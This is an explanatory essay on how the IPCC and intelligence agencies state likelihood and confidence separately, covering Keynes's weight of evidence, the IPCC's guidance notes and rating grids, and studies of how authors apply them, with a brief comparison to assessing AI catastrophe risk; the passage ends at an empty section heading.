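# Likelihood and confidence language in climate and intelligence assessments, and its use for AI risk

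## Why would an assessment state likelihood and confidence separately?

A scientific assessment is a report, usually written for governments, in which a group of experts judges what the published research on a question supports. The best-known assessments come from the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), a United Nations body whose first report appeared in 1990. For most main findings, its authors state either how probable the finding is or how well supported it is, and for some they state both. They have developed a fixed vocabulary for this, and intelligence agencies, which also brief governments on uncertain matters, have developed a similar one.

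Hill (2019), in *Confidence in Belief, Weight of Evidence and Uncertainty Reporting*, quotes an IPCC finding that states both likelihood and confidence. The IPCC had "medium confidence" that 1983–2012 was "likely" the warmest 30-year period of the last 1,400 years in the Northern Hemisphere. In IPCC usage, "likely" means a probability of at least 66%, while "medium confidence" rates the support for the finding. The probability expresses how strongly the assessors believe the claim. As Hill points out, it can't be a frequency, because those thirty years either were the warmest or were not.

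Likelihood, then, is the probability that an outcome occurs or that a statement is true. Authors can give it as a number or in a word with a numerical range attached. Confidence is a rating of how good the support for a finding is, and it sits on a scale of its own. Mastrandrea, Field and colleagues (2010), in *Guidance Note for Lead Authors of the IPCC Fifth Assessment Report*, tell authors to base it on the type, amount, quality and consistency of the evidence and on the degree of agreement. They also warn against reading it as a probability: "high confidence" does not mean 80% or 90%. Nor is it the "95% confidence" that a statistician attaches to an interval in a single study. (The wording has shifted over the years. In the previous assessment round, according to the IPCC (2010), confidence concerned whether the underlying data, models or analyses were correct, and likelihood concerned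 whether specific outcomes would occur.)

Probability words such as "likely", "unlikely" and "remote" stand in for numbers, but in ordinary speech people haven't agreed on which numbers. Calibrated language is a fixed vocabulary with published definitions, so readers can look up what an author means by "likely".

The word "calibrated" can be confusing because forecasters and the IPCC use it differently. A forecaster is well calibrated if, of all the events to which she gives a 70% chance, about 70% happen. The IPCC's language is calibrated in the sense that its terms were defined in advance, which is no evidence of how accurate its judgments have been. An author could use "likely" exactly as the IPCC's table prescribes and still be overconfident every time, while a weather forecaster who gives only percentages could have an excellent record without defining any words. If a hundred independent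 findings are each given a probability of 80%, and those probabilities are well calibrated in the forecasting sense, about twenty of the findings should turn out false. If none did, the probabilities were probably too low.

### Two coins at 50%

Suppose one coin has landed heads 5,000 times in 10,000 tosses. A second coin may be bent, but nobody has tossed it or knows which side it favours, if either. The probability of heads on the next toss is 50% for both coins, for the first because of its record and for the second because there is no reason to favour either side. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* uses a similar pair of coins to distinguish the balance of the evidence, which is even for both coins, from its weight, which is greater for the first.

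Suppose each coin is now tossed and comes up heads. If every possible bias was equally probable before any tosses, Laplace's formula gives the probability of heads on the next toss as (*h* + 1)/(*n* + 2) after *h* heads in *n* tosses. The estimate for the untested coin rises from 1/2 to 2/3, while the estimate for the tested coin rises from 5,001/10,002, which is exactly one half, to 5,002/10,003, or about 50.005%. Ten heads in a row would take the untested coin to 92% and the tested coin to 50.05%. The size of the change depends on the starting assumption (someone who thinks bent coins are rare should move less), but under any reasonable assumption the untested coin's estimate moves far more.

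Suppose a bettor wins $100 if she calls the next toss correctly. With either coin, the bet is worth $50 to her. Before she calls, someone offers to show her one trial toss for a fee. With the untested coin, she should call whichever side came up in the trial, which wins with probability 2/3. That raises the value of the bet to $66.67, so the trial is worth up to $16.67. With the tested coin, the same trial raises the value of the bet by only half a cent. If the fee is one dollar, she should buy the trial for the untested coin and refuse it for the tested one. The likelihood is 50% for both coins, but a confidence rating would let her tell which situation she is in.

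The IPCC's rules are stricter than this example. Mastrandrea and colleagues forbid authors to use "about as likely as not", the term for probabilities around one half, to express a lack of knowledge. For the untested coin, an IPCC team should describe how little evidence there is and give no probability.

### Keynes on the weight of evidence

The philosophical source of the distinction is the economist John Maynard Keynes. In *A Treatise on Probability* (Keynes, 1921), he separated the probability of a conclusion, which depends on the balance between favourable and unfavourable evidence, from the weight of the argument for it, which depends on the total amount of relevant evidence. New relevant evidence can raise the probability, lower it, or leave it unchanged, but it always adds weight. Keynes illustrated this with two urns, one known to hold black and white balls in equal proportions and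 the other holding them in unknown proportions. The probability of drawing white is 1/2 for both urns, but that estimate has more weight for the urn whose contents we know.

Keynes pointed out that an argument with more weight is not more likely to be right, and that more weight doesn't have to mean a narrower range. Both points apply to confidence ratings. The 50% for the untested coin is correct given what the bettor knows, even if the coin turns out to have two heads. As for the range, suppose a quantity might be 5, 6, 7, 8 or 9, and new evidence rules out 6 and 7. We know more, yet the remaining possibilities can be more spread out. So a wide range in an assessment is not by itself a sign of low confidence, because the assessors may have excellent grounds for giving a wide one.

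Keynes also argued that a claim and its denial always have equal weight. If engineers have almost no evidence about whether a dam will fail, they have equally little about whether it will hold. Readers can easily forget this when they see a phrase like "low confidence", which in everyday English suggests that something probably isn't so.

IPCC confidence is related to Keynes's concept of weight, but it also depends on consistency and agreement. If one witness reports that a coin favours heads and an equally reliable one reports that it favours tails, each report adds weight on Keynes's account because each is relevant. An IPCC author team could reasonably be less confident after hearing the second witness than after hearing only the first. Hill, who traces the line from Keynes to present-day practice, treats the IPCC's ratings and the similar ones used by US defence intelligence analysts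 as reflecting the amount and quality of evidence, among other things. A low rating may therefore reflect too few studies or disagreement among them, and the reader can't tell which without the authors' explanation.

Keynes was unsure whether the weight of evidence mattered in practice. It seemed to him that someone choosing a course of action ought to consider weight as well as probability, but he struggled to think of a clear example. He also could not find a principle for when to stop collecting evidence and act. Economists have since called this the "stopping problem" (for example, in *On Keynes's conception of the weight of evidence*).

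Part of the answer came soon afterwards. In *Weight or the Value of Knowledge*, a note published long after his death, Ramsey (1990) proved that free information never lowers the expected value of a decision. Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, finds an early version of the argument in a 1931 article by the Polish logician Janina Hosiasson. The best-known proof is I. J. Good's, from 1967. Any gain comes entirely from the chance that the evidence will change what one does. After one trial toss of the untested coin has come up heads, a single further trial is worth nothing to the bettor. If it shows heads, she still calls heads, and if it shows tails, she is back at even odds and may still call heads. Two more trials together raise the value of the bet from $66.67 to $70, because two tails would make her switch, so a bettor who valued trials one at a time would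 stop too soon.

Keynes's question has an answer when someone can list the possible results in advance and put a probability on each. This is easy for coin tosses, but a government deciding how much more research to fund before it acts can rarely do it. It has to rely on something rougher, such as a rating of how solid the present estimate is.

### When the decision cannot wait

If the bettor can't buy a trial toss and must call now, she should be indifferent between the two bets under the standard theory. In that theory, people attach a single probability to each outcome and choose the option with the highest expected value, and here both bets are worth $50. A defender of the theory can add that it accounts for weight through how far each coin's estimate would move after another toss, but that this difference doesn't affect a bet that has to be settled today.

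Many people would still rather bet on the tested coin. Daniel Ellsberg's 1961 problem shows that this preference is inconsistent with the standard theory. An urn holds 30 red marbles and 60 that are blue or yellow in unknown proportion. Many people prefer a bet on red to a bet on blue, and also prefer a bet on "blue or yellow" to a bet on "red or yellow". If they are maximising expected value, the first preference requires red to be more probable than blue and the second requires the reverse, so no set of probabilities fits both. Whether these people are making a mistake is still disputed. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports experiments in which the pattern was less common than usually thought. It also gives a deflationary explanation, that people apply a rule of thumb from ordinary life, where whoever offers you a bet may have rigged it.

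Hill thinks the preference can be reasonable. He proposes that the higher the stakes of a decision, the more confidence a person should have in a belief before using it to decide. In his model, a person holds a precise estimate with low confidence and vaguer estimates with higher confidence. For a barely tested urn, she might hold "one half" with little confidence and "between a quarter and three quarters" with much more. For a small bet, she uses one half. For a large one, she uses the range and, if she is cautious, values the bet at the bottom of it, so a bet with a $1 million prize is worth $250,000 to her instead of $500,000. With a well-tested urn, she can still use one half at any reasonable level of confidence.

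If Hill is right, assessors have a practical reason to keep the two judgements apart, because they don't know what their readers have to decide. An official wording a leaflet and an official setting the height of a sea wall may read the same finding, and the second may want firmer support before relying on it. How much support is enough depends on the stakes and on how cautious a government wants to be, and those are not scientific questions. Assessors who folded their doubts into a single adjusted number would be making that choice for the government. Not everyone will accept Hill's principle, but the trial toss gives a reason for separate ratings even under the standard theory, whenever waiting or further research is an option.

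### How an assessment differs from a study or a forecast

Assessment authors mostly collect no new data. They weigh other people's, often from fields with quite different standards of proof, whereas a single study reports what one team found with one method. *Confidence levels and likelihood terms in IPCC reports* (Kause, Bruine De Bruin and colleagues) describes the aim as informing policymakers and the public about the state of the evidence and its uncertainties. A forecast gives a probability for an event that will or won't happen by some date, after which anyone can score it. Many assessment findings concern causes, the distant past, or what would follow from a given path of emissions, so readers may never get a result to score them against.

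That makes the rating of support more important than it would be for a weather forecaster, whose past forecasts readers can check against the weather. For the same reason, Mastrandrea and colleagues require a "traceable account", a passage in the chapter that sets out the evidence and agreement behind each key finding. Governments then review the report's summary sentence by sentence before they approve it.

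A description of the evidence is not enough either. *Uncertainty* (2022), a chapter in Kari De Pryck and Mike Hulme's edited book on the IPCC, points out that describing the level of understanding helps readers see the basis for a judgement but doesn't tell them how likely the authors think the outcome is. A minister told only that the evidence on a flood risk is robust still doesn't know whether to expect the flood.

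AI catastrophe means very large and hard-to-reverse harm from AI, up to human extinction, whether through misuse, loss of control over AI systems or systemic failure. People compare assessing this risk with assessing climate change because governments are asking for much the same service. In both cases, the literature is large and disputed, the worst outcomes would be severe and have poorly known probabilities, and much depends on what people do in the meantime. The United Nations has set up a scientific panel on AI, which commentators often liken to the IPCC. But climate scientists have long measurement records and well-tested physics, whereas nobody has observed an AI catastrophe and experts who estimate its probability disagree widely. Any probability an assessor gave would therefore be more like the 50% for the untested coin than the 50% for the tested one, but a reader who saw only the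 number could not tell.

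## How does the IPCC scale work?

The IPCC needed three guidance notes in ten years to arrive at separate ratings for likelihood and confidence. Working Group I assesses the physics of the climate, Working Group II the impacts of climate change and how people adapt, and Working Group III the ways of cutting emissions. The physicists, ecologists and economists in these groups express doubt in different ways, and with each new note the IPCC tried to get them to use the same words for the same thing.

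The early IPCC reports had no common system for expressing confidence. In 1990, Working Group I sorted its main findings under headings by how sure it was of them. In the second report, most Working Group II chapters gave confidence levels for their findings, but the other groups were not required to do so.

### Three guidance notes

Richard Moss and Stephen Schneider wrote the first common guidance in 2000, for the Third Assessment Report. Each level on their confidence scale stood for a range of probabilities, with "very high confidence" meaning 95% or more, "medium confidence" 33% to 67%, and "very low confidence" 5% or less. They added four descriptions of the state of knowledge, running from "speculative" to "well established", and asked authors to record how they reached each judgement. They also invited authors to argue with the guidance and revise it later.

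Working Group II followed the guidance closely. Working Group I, whose evidence was largely statistical, created its own likelihood scale, and Working Group III used no fixed vocabulary at all. The scale used for findings in the combined report therefore depended on which group had written them. *Uncertainty* describes author teams adapting the guidance chapter by chapter, which made sense to scholars but didn't help readers.

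The 2005 note, for the Fourth Assessment Report, was meant to bring all three groups into one framework. It grew out of a workshop in Maynooth, Ireland, whose report the IPCC (2004) published along with the note. The note kept the confidence scale, adopted Working Group I's likelihood scale, and split the description of knowledge into the amount of evidence and the degree of agreement. In effect, each group could still choose the approach that suited its literature. Working Group I mostly used likelihood, and Working Group II mostly used confidence. Working Group III used only evidence and agreement, because it thought that findings about human choices were not well suited to numbers.

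Confidence still had numbers attached, which made it hard to distinguish from likelihood. "Very high confidence" meant at least a 9 in 10 chance that a statement was correct, while "very likely" meant a probability above 90% that something had happened or would happen. The drafters intended confidence to apply to the analysis and likelihood to the outcome. But if the statement is that something has happened, the chance that it is correct is the same as the chance that the thing happened. In its 2007 summary, Working Group II wrote that human-caused warming had "likely" had a discernible influence on many physical and biological systems. It then made almost the same claim with "high confidence". It isn't clear whether the second claim was supposed to be stronger.

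Author teams also differed over how to handle doubts about their models. Suppose the models give an outcome a 92% probability, but the team suspects that they leave out an important process. One team might write "very likely" and separately report medium confidence in the models. Another might include the doubt in the probability and write "likely". The Working Group I chapter on the causes of observed warming used the second approach. It lowered its likelihoods to allow for uncertainties that the statistical studies had missed, but did not say by how much. Either approach is defensible, though only the second is correct if likelihood means the probability of the outcome with everything taken into account. Two teams with identical evidence could therefore publish different words, and readers would not know why.

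In 2010, the InterAcademy Council, an organisation of national science academies, reviewed the IPCC's procedures after errors in the 2007 report caused a scandal. It recommended that all three working groups adopt the scale Working Group III had used, which describes the amount of evidence and the degree of agreement. It also objected to authors using the confidence scale to assign subjective probabilities to ill-defined outcomes. "High confidence" in a vague claim means little, because such a claim is hard to get wrong.

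Mastrandrea and colleagues wrote the present guidance later that year, after all three groups met at Jasper Ridge, California. They took part of the council's advice. The assessment of every key finding now starts with evidence and agreement, and confidence no longer has any numbers. But they kept likelihood as a further step for findings that can support it. They also broadened "evidence" to include quality and consistency as well as amount, and changed its top rating from "much" to "robust". The IPCC used this note for its Fifth Assessment Report and, unrevised, for its Sixth.

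### Rating the evidence and the agreement

An author team starts with the literature behind a possible finding. This evidence may include theory, observations, experiments, model results and formally collected expert judgements. The team rates it as "limited", "medium" or "robust". Mastrandrea and colleagues say that evidence is generally most robust when several independent lines of high-quality evidence agree. Ten papers that all analyse one satellite record would therefore count for less than ten that use independent data, since a fault in the satellite would affect all of them.

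The team then rates agreement as "low", "medium" or "high". This means agreement across the scientific community, not just within the chapter team. It is also different from consistency between studies. Every study might report the same effect, and researchers might still not accept it because the studies are small or share a weakness. Scientists may also agree on something for good theoretical reasons when hardly anyone has measured it.

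With three ratings for each, there are nine combinations, and what a team may report depends on the combination:

| | Limited evidence | Medium evidence | Robust evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| **High agreement** | Confidence or likelihood, if possible | Confidence or likelihood, if possible | Confidence or likelihood |
| **Medium agreement** | Confidence, if possible | Confidence, if possible | Confidence or likelihood, if possible |
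| **Low agreement** | Evidence and agreement terms only | Confidence, if possible | Confidence or likelihood, if possible |

Where a team can't take the further step, it reports the two ratings themselves, for example "medium evidence, low agreement".

Mastrandrea and colleagues warn that groups making these judgements tend to converge on a view and then become too sure of it, and that they stay too close to numbers from earlier reports. Mastrandrea and colleagues suggest, but don't require, that each author write down an individual assessment before the discussion starts. This might help because it is awkward to say "low" once a senior colleague has said "high".

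### From the grid to a confidence level

Confidence has five levels: very low, low, medium, high and very high. It rises as evidence and agreement improve, but the IPCC deliberately gives no formula for deriving it from them. Two findings with medium evidence and high agreement can therefore have different confidence levels. This flexibility is reasonable because "medium" evidence can mean a few excellent experiments or many mediocre surveys, and a formula would treat them alike. However, two careful teams could read the same literature and assign confidence levels one step apart, so it is important that they explain their reasoning in the traceable account.

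Mastrandrea and colleagues reserve "low" and "very low" confidence for areas of major concern, and they ask authors to explain carefully why they are presenting such a finding. Readers can therefore take either rating as a warning that something important is poorly understood. Without this restriction, low confidence might be the most common rating, since weakly supported claims far outnumber well supported ones. A poorly understood process that might raise sea levels by a metre belongs in a report even if the evidence for it is thin, because a coastal planner would want to know about it, but an equally speculative claim with no serious consequences can be left out.

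*Uncertainty* raises the more basic objection that if every key finding needs a rating, research that is hard to rate tends not to produce key findings. The chapter refers to small-scale anthropological studies, interpretive social science and Indigenous knowledge, some of which might be essential to understanding how communities cope with a changing climate. The option of reporting only evidence and agreement partly answers this objection. But a report written for 195 governments consists mostly of general claims, and a careful study of one village would probably be rated "limited evidence" for any of them.

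### When authors can give a likelihood

A team that has evaluated its confidence can go on to likelihood if the evidence supports a probability. The probability may come from statistics, from models or from a formal survey of experts. Mastrandrea and colleagues define seven terms and permit three more from the previous report, which have an asterisk here:

| Term | Probability of the outcome |
|---|---|
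| Virtually certain | 99–100% |
| Extremely likely* | 95–100% |
| Very likely | 90–100% |
| Likely | 66–100% |
| More likely than not* | more than 50%, up to 100% |
| About as likely as not | 33–66% |
| Unlikely | 0–33% |
| Very unlikely | 0–10% |
| Extremely unlikely* | 0–5% |
| Exceptionally unlikely | 0–1% |

The ranges overlap. "Likely" means 66% to 100%, so anything that is very likely or virtually certain is also likely. Authors are supposed to choose the wording that conveys the most information, so a team that could defend "very likely" should have used it. A reader may therefore reasonably guess that a "likely" finding falls short of 90%, but the definition doesn't guarantee it.

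Because the ranges overlap, a team may use "likely" when it is sure that a probability is at least two thirds but can't say whether it is 70% or 95%. The word commits the team only to the lower limit. This makes "likely" findings hard to score, since the record would fit the definition whether 70 or 98 out of a hundred turned out true. The drafters also describe the boundaries as "fuzzy", so a team need not settle whether a probability is 65% or 67%. When there is enough information, they prefer a numerical range or a full probability distribution to the words.

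Some claims contain both a quantity and a likelihood, which are easy to confuse. In 2007, Working Group I concluded that most of the warming since the mid-twentieth century was very likely due to the increase in greenhouse gases from human activity. "Most" means more than half of the warming, while "very likely" means the claim has at least a 90% probability of being true. *Uncertainty* reports that at the 2021 meeting where governments approved Working Group I's summary, the Saudi Arabian delegation argued that "more than 50%" went with "likely" rather than "very likely". The delegation was treating a share of an effect as a probability.

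Mastrandrea and colleagues also set out how much authors should say about a quantity, such as future rainfall in a region, given what they know about it:

| What the authors know | What they report |
|---|---|
| The quantity is ambiguous, or they understand the processes poorly or can't measure them | Evidence and agreement terms, without a confidence level |
| The direction of change, but not its size | Confidence, if possible |
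| The order of magnitude | Confidence, if possible |
| A range | Likelihood for the range, if possible; otherwise confidence |
| The probability of an event or a set of outcomes | Likelihood |
| A full probability distribution | The distribution, as a graph or as percentiles |

In the last two cases, confidence should be high or very high, and the authors don't have to state it. If a report calls something "very likely" without stating a confidence level, the reader can assume that confidence is at least high. Authors may sometimes give a probability with less support, but they then have to state the confidence level, as in the "medium confidence" finding about the warmth of 1983–2012.

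When one finding depends on another, IPCC authors should rate the cause and the effect separately. For example, glaciologists might be quite sure that glaciers will speed up if the ice shelf in front of them collapses, but have little idea whether the shelf will collapse this century. A single rating for both would hide what they do know.

### When a finding needs no rating

Authors may state a finding as plain fact when the evidence and understanding are overwhelming. In 2007, Working Group I wrote that the warming of the climate system was "unequivocal", without attaching a likelihood or confidence level, because several independent lines of evidence supported the finding. It did not call human influence on the warming unequivocal until 2021. In 1995, it had said only that the balance of evidence suggested a discernible human influence on the climate, and in 2007 that greenhouse gases had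 "very likely" caused most of the recent warming.

Some governments resisted this last step. *Uncertainty* reports that at the approval meeting, Saudi Arabia objected to the word "unequivocal" and India thought confidence in human influence varied between the atmosphere, the ocean and the land. Valérie Masson-Delmotte, who co-chaired Working Group I, replied that the sentence was a statement of fact and that the authors agreed on it. The word stayed in, and the final sentence named the atmosphere, ocean and land instead of the "climate system".

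Germany's delegation raised the opposite objection, asking why it was only "virtually certain", rather than a fact, that the land would go on warming more than the ocean surface. The authors answered that natural variability could temporarily hide the difference in the near term or with little further warming. A plain statement of fact would have concealed this exception. Germany's question was still fair, because adding a rating to an established fact can make it sound doubtful.

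### Climate sensitivity, from evidence to sentence

Equilibrium climate sensitivity is how much the Earth's surface would eventually warm if carbon dioxide in the air doubled from its pre-industrial level and stayed there. Working Group I estimated it from four lines of evidence in its 2021 report, part of the Sixth Assessment.

Physical processes supply one of them. A doubling of carbon dioxide adds about 3.93 watts of heating per square metre. As the planet warms, it sheds more energy to space, by a central estimate of 1.16 watts per square metre for each degree. This second number, *λ*, already allows for feedbacks such as changes in clouds and water vapour. Warming stops when the extra loss equals the extra heating, *F*, so the sensitivity is

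*S* = *F*/*λ* = 3.93/1.16 ≈ 3.4°C.

Uncertainty about feedbacks affects *S* unevenly. The sensitivity falls to 2.5°C if *λ* is 0.4 higher than the central estimate, and rises to 5.2°C if *λ* is 0.4 lower. The increase is twice as large as the decrease, which makes large values of *S* hard to rule out using the physics alone.

The second line of evidence compares the warming since the nineteenth century with the heating that caused it and the heat that the oceans took up. This is good evidence against low sensitivities but weaker evidence against high ones, because the oceans may not yet have warmed in the pattern they will eventually follow. The third line, ancient climates, is evidence against very high sensitivities, because if the climate were extremely sensitive, ice ages should have been colder and ancient warm periods hotter than the geological record indicates. The fourth line uses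 relationships that hold across many climate models between sensitivity and something scientists can observe today. The observation then indicates which sensitivities are plausible. The models' own sensitivities, which were above 5°C in some of the newest models, were not a separate line of evidence.

Combining four imperfect estimates can give a better estimate than any one of them if their errors are independent. In the simplest case, two independent estimates of 3°C, each with a standard error of 1°C, combine into an estimate of 3°C with a standard error of about 0.7°C. With four such estimates, the standard error falls to 0.5°C. If all four share a flaw, the true uncertainty is larger than this calculation gives. The real lines of evidence don't fit this simple case as neatly, and the authors had to use judgement to combine them.

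On the grid, the evidence was robust because there were several largely independent lines of good quality, and agreement between them was high. That justified high confidence for most of the result. The authors could also put probabilities on ranges of values, so they used likelihood terms as well. They gave a best estimate of 3°C and a likely range of 2.5°C to 4°C, with high confidence. The very likely range was 2°C to 5°C, with high confidence in the lower limit and medium confidence in the upper one.

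The probability that the true value lies between 2.5°C and 4°C is therefore at least 66%, which leaves up to a third for values outside that range. The wider range covers at least 90%. If the rest is split equally between the two ends, the chance of a sensitivity above 5°C is about 5%. The upper limit got a lower confidence rating because the evidence did not allow the authors to rule out higher values. They could have raised the limit until they had high confidence in it, accounting for their doubt by widening the range, much as some teams in 2007 had accounted for doubts by adjusting their likelihoods. Instead they kept 5°C and marked it "medium confidence", so readers can see both the estimate and the doubt about it. The rating doesn't show whether the limit might be too high or too low, so readers have to check the explanation in the chapter.

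In earlier reports, the result depended on how well the evidence agreed as well as on how much there was. In 2007, Working Group I gave a likely range of 2°C to 4.5°C with a best estimate of about 3°C, and added that substantially higher values "cannot be excluded", a phrase that was not on any of the scales. In 2013, after many more studies, it widened the likely range to 1.5°C to 4.5°C and gave no best estimate, because different lines of evidence pointed to different values. This fits Keynes's observation that more evidence need not mean a narrower range. The range narrowed in 2021, once the lines of evidence agreed more closely.

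### The Seventh Assessment

The IPCC began its seventh cycle in 2023, and it appears still to be using the 2010 note. No revised version has turned up among its documents of 2025 and 2026. The most direct evidence is the IPCC's *Background material* (2026), a briefing for two workshops that met in Reading, England, in February 2026. Its authors cite the 2010 note as the basis for confidence statements and reproduce the grid of evidence and agreement. (They were members of the workshops' steering committee, and the IPCC has not endorsed the briefing.)

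The IPCC's chair had proposed the two workshops a year earlier, in *Proposals for Expert Meetings and Workshops for the Seventh Assessment Cycle* (2025). One was on Indigenous, local and practitioner knowledge. The other was on methods of assessment, including artificial intelligence and systematic reviews, and aimed partly to strengthen the treatment of uncertainty. The briefing describes GRADE, the system that medical reviewers use to rate evidence, as complementary to the IPCC's guidance. It says there is room for more detailed guidance on particular kinds of evidence to supplement the 2010 note. It also says that AI systems can't assign confidence or likelihood ratings, partly because general-purpose language models tend to be overconfident.

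In June 2026, the IPCC (2026) published the recommendations of the workshop on diverse knowledge. None of them concerns the uncertainty guidance, but a proposal to change it was more likely to come from the methods workshop. Participants did recommend that the IPCC assess "values-based, place-based, culturally relevant information" alongside scientific, technical and economic evidence, which could affect the ratings indirectly. If governments agreed, authors would have to work out what "robust" means for evidence such as a community's knowledge of its own coastline.

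The IPCC's general rules have not changed recently either. Governments last made major revisions to them in 2010 and 2011 and are supposed to review them every five years. According to the IPCC, governments left the review to future sessions when they met in Bangkok in March 2026. Working Group I's first full draft was open to expert reviewers from 10 August to 2 October 2026 (IPCC, 2026). cash.ch's *Weltklimarat kann weiterarbeiten* reports that governments are due to meet in Singapore in March 2027 to take up a special report on cities. The IPCC could still revise the guidance during this cycle, but Working Group I's authors would then have to go back over ratings they have already drafted.

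## Do climate authors apply the scale consistently?

Climate authors don't all use their shared vocabulary the same way. Some treat confidence and likelihood as two ways of expressing one judgement, while others treat them as answers to different questions, and readers usually can't tell which approach an author took. The best evidence comes from *Confident, likely, or both?* (Janzwood 2020), a study of three special reports that the IPCC published in 2018 and 2019 on warming of 1.5°C, land, and the ocean and frozen regions. Janzwood counted the calibrated terms in the chapters and summaries, then interviewed 14 people. Some were authors from two chapters of the land report and two of the ocean report, and the others were members of the IPCC Bureau who train and support authors.

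### Counting the terms

Confidence terms dominated the summaries for policymakers, the short documents that governments approve. They made up 79% of the calibrated terms in the 1.5°C summary, 94% in the land summary and over 98% in the ocean summary. Terms for evidence and agreement had almost disappeared from the summaries, though authors still used them often in the chapters. Low ratings were also rare in the summaries but fairly common in the chapters. Calibrated terms became more frequent overall, rising from about four per page in the summaries of the Fourth Assessment to about eleven in the 2019 land and ocean summaries.

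Katharine Mach, who co-wrote the 2010 guidance, had published a similar count of the Fourth and Fifth Assessments with colleagues in 2017. Janzwood reports that they found Working Group I used likelihood terms more than the other two groups in both assessments, while all three groups moved towards confidence terms. The special reports had authors from all three groups, but the difference between the groups persisted. In the 1.5°C report, 71% of the likelihood terms were in one chapter, which had 42% of the report's Working Group I authors.

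Some of this difference is reasonable, because climate models produce probabilities and studies of topics such as land ownership mostly don't. But authors also differed over whether to convert evidence and agreement terms into a confidence level, which Mach and colleagues attribute to "somewhat arbitrary working-group and disciplinary preferences".

In *CLIMATEX*, Lacombe, Wu and Dilworth (2023) searched the three main Sixth Assessment reports and collected 8,094 sentences that ended with a confidence rating. "Very low confidence" was so rare that they left it out of their dataset, so in practice the five-level scale has four levels. Because they searched only for confidence ratings at the ends of sentences, their dataset can't show whether the working groups had become more alike in their use of likelihood.

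### What authors found unclear

Although the guidance gives no formula for confidence, most of Janzwood's interviewees used the grid of evidence and agreement as a conversion table, turning "limited evidence, high agreement" into "medium confidence". Some of them converted every clear case and kept the evidence and agreement terms for awkward combinations such as "robust evidence, medium agreement". Others used those terms throughout the chapter and converted them to confidence levels only for the summary.

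Two interviewees distinguished between the scales, taking "robust evidence" to describe the literature and "high confidence" to mean that the authors would stand behind the conclusion. So one "medium confidence" rating may come from looking up a cell in a table, while another may be a judgement that a team argued over for hours.

Authors were also unsure which sentences needed a rating. One asked where established fact ends and "very high confidence" begins. Another had a chapter leader who wanted every section to end with a rated sentence. Some teams wrote the text first and added ratings once they knew which findings would go into the summary. Janzwood reasonably objects to this, because an assessment differs from a literature review in judging how well the literature supports a claim. The interviewees mostly blamed a lack of time. Nearly all IPCC authors do this work on top of their jobs,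 and the special reports had shorter deadlines than the main ones.

Haste may also explain why "likely" sometimes appeared in its everyday sense. The land report stated that large shifts in land use "will likely be necessary", apparently without assigning a probability to the claim.

Interviewees confirmed that they often merged two findings, each with its own rating, into a broader finding with one rating. This is hard to do well. If two independent findings each have a 70% chance of being true, each is "likely", but the chance that both are true is only 49%. Authors can't do this calculation with confidence ratings, which have no numbers.

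Only two of the fourteen interviewees had worked on a Working Group I report, so the interviews provide little evidence about the group that uses likelihood most. They provide better evidence about confidence ratings, for which Janzwood proposes a modest remedy. Each chapter team would start by choosing a rule for converting evidence and agreement into confidence, then follow it and print it in the chapter.

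A recent preprint, *Operationalising the IPCC uncertainty guidance for climate policy evaluation*, recommends a larger change for studies that measure what a climate policy achieved. It argues that the guidance is difficult to apply and that confidence ratings often rest on expert judgement instead of a process that someone else could repeat. It recommends basing ratings on systematic reviews, which search for all the studies on a question by a method set in advance, and suggests interim steps where no such review exists. Two teams using the same review would be rating the same studies, but they could still disagree about how many good studies make the evidence "robust". For a policy that no government has tried, there would be no results to review.

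### What could "very likely, low confidence" mean?

More training would not remove all the confusion, because philosophers and risk researchers disagree about what the two scales measure. Wüthrich distinguished two interpretations in *Conceptualizing uncertainty* (2016), and Janzwood found both among the interviewees.

Under one interpretation, both scales measure how strongly the authors believe a finding. Authors use likelihood when they have numbers to go on and confidence when they don't, so "very likely, low confidence" would be a contradiction. Under the other, which most of the interviewees held, likelihood is the result of a model or statistical analysis, and confidence is the authors' own judgment. The phrase then makes sense, because a model could give a probability above 90% and the authors could have a low opinion of the model.

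The trouble with this second interpretation is that the likelihood may be a number that the authors themselves don't believe. Suppose a model gives a 95% chance that summers in some region will become drier. The team thinks there is an even chance that the model is no guide at all to rainfall there, in which case drier and wetter summers are equally probable. The team's own probability is then

0.5 × 95% + 0.5 × 50% = 72.5%.

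If likelihood means the probability of the outcome, the team should write "likely" instead of "very likely" to account for its doubts about the model. A farmer who reads "very likely, low confidence" would have to lower the probability herself, without knowing how strong those doubts are.

Janzwood also describes the philosopher Eric Winsberg's suggestion that confidence concerns how resilient a probability is. In that case, "very likely, low confidence" means the authors put the probability above 90% but think the next good study could change it a lot. They are like the bettor with the untested coin. This seems the best interpretation, because the probability is the authors' own and the confidence rating still adds information.

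The risk researchers Terje Aven and Ortwin Renn object to the IPCC's rule that confidence is not a probability. If a probability is a degree of belief, then an expert's confidence that a finding is true is a probability, and she could give it as a number. This is a good objection if confidence means belief in the finding. It is weaker if confidence is a rating of the finding's support, because a single probability can't express that, as the two coins show.

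The likelihoods may have a deeper problem, because no single standard meaning of "probability" fits all of them. Dethier (2023), in *Interpreting the Probabilistic Language in IPCC Reports*, points out that IPCC authors calculate some with Bayesian statistics, which give degrees of belief, and others with frequentist statistics, which describe how often a method would go wrong in repeated use. Dethier concludes that the likelihood terms express only how compatible the evidence is with a claim, according to whichever method the authors used. If so, authors who write "very likely" aren't committing to nine-to-one odds, although an official deciding on flood defences would naturally use the phrase that way.

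### Is agreement a kind of evidence?

In the guidance, "agreement" means agreement across the scientific community. *Statistical Language Backs Conservatism in Climate-Change Assessments* (Herrando-Pérez, Bradshaw and colleagues, 2019) instead describes it as the proportion of lines of evidence that support the same conclusion. If that description is right, agreement is hard to distinguish from the consistency of the evidence, and a team that rates both may be counting the same thing twice.

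If "agreement" means agreement among experts, its value depends on how independent they are. Suppose two experts each judge claims of some kind correctly 80% of the time, and a claim is equally likely to be true or false before either judges it. If both independently accept it, the probability that it is true rises to 0.64/(0.64 + 0.04), or about 94%. If both are repeating the same paper, the second opinion adds nothing and the probability stays at 80%. In a small field where everyone has read the same five papers, "high agreement" could mostly restate what those papers found. Wüthrich makes the related complaint that the framework, even when read charitably, depends on untenable assumptions about how evidence adds up.

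Disagreement can be more informative than agreement, since experts may doubt a result for reasons not yet published in journals. The ratings should still include agreement, but a traceable account should explain whether the experts had separate grounds for their views.

### Nested sets of probabilities

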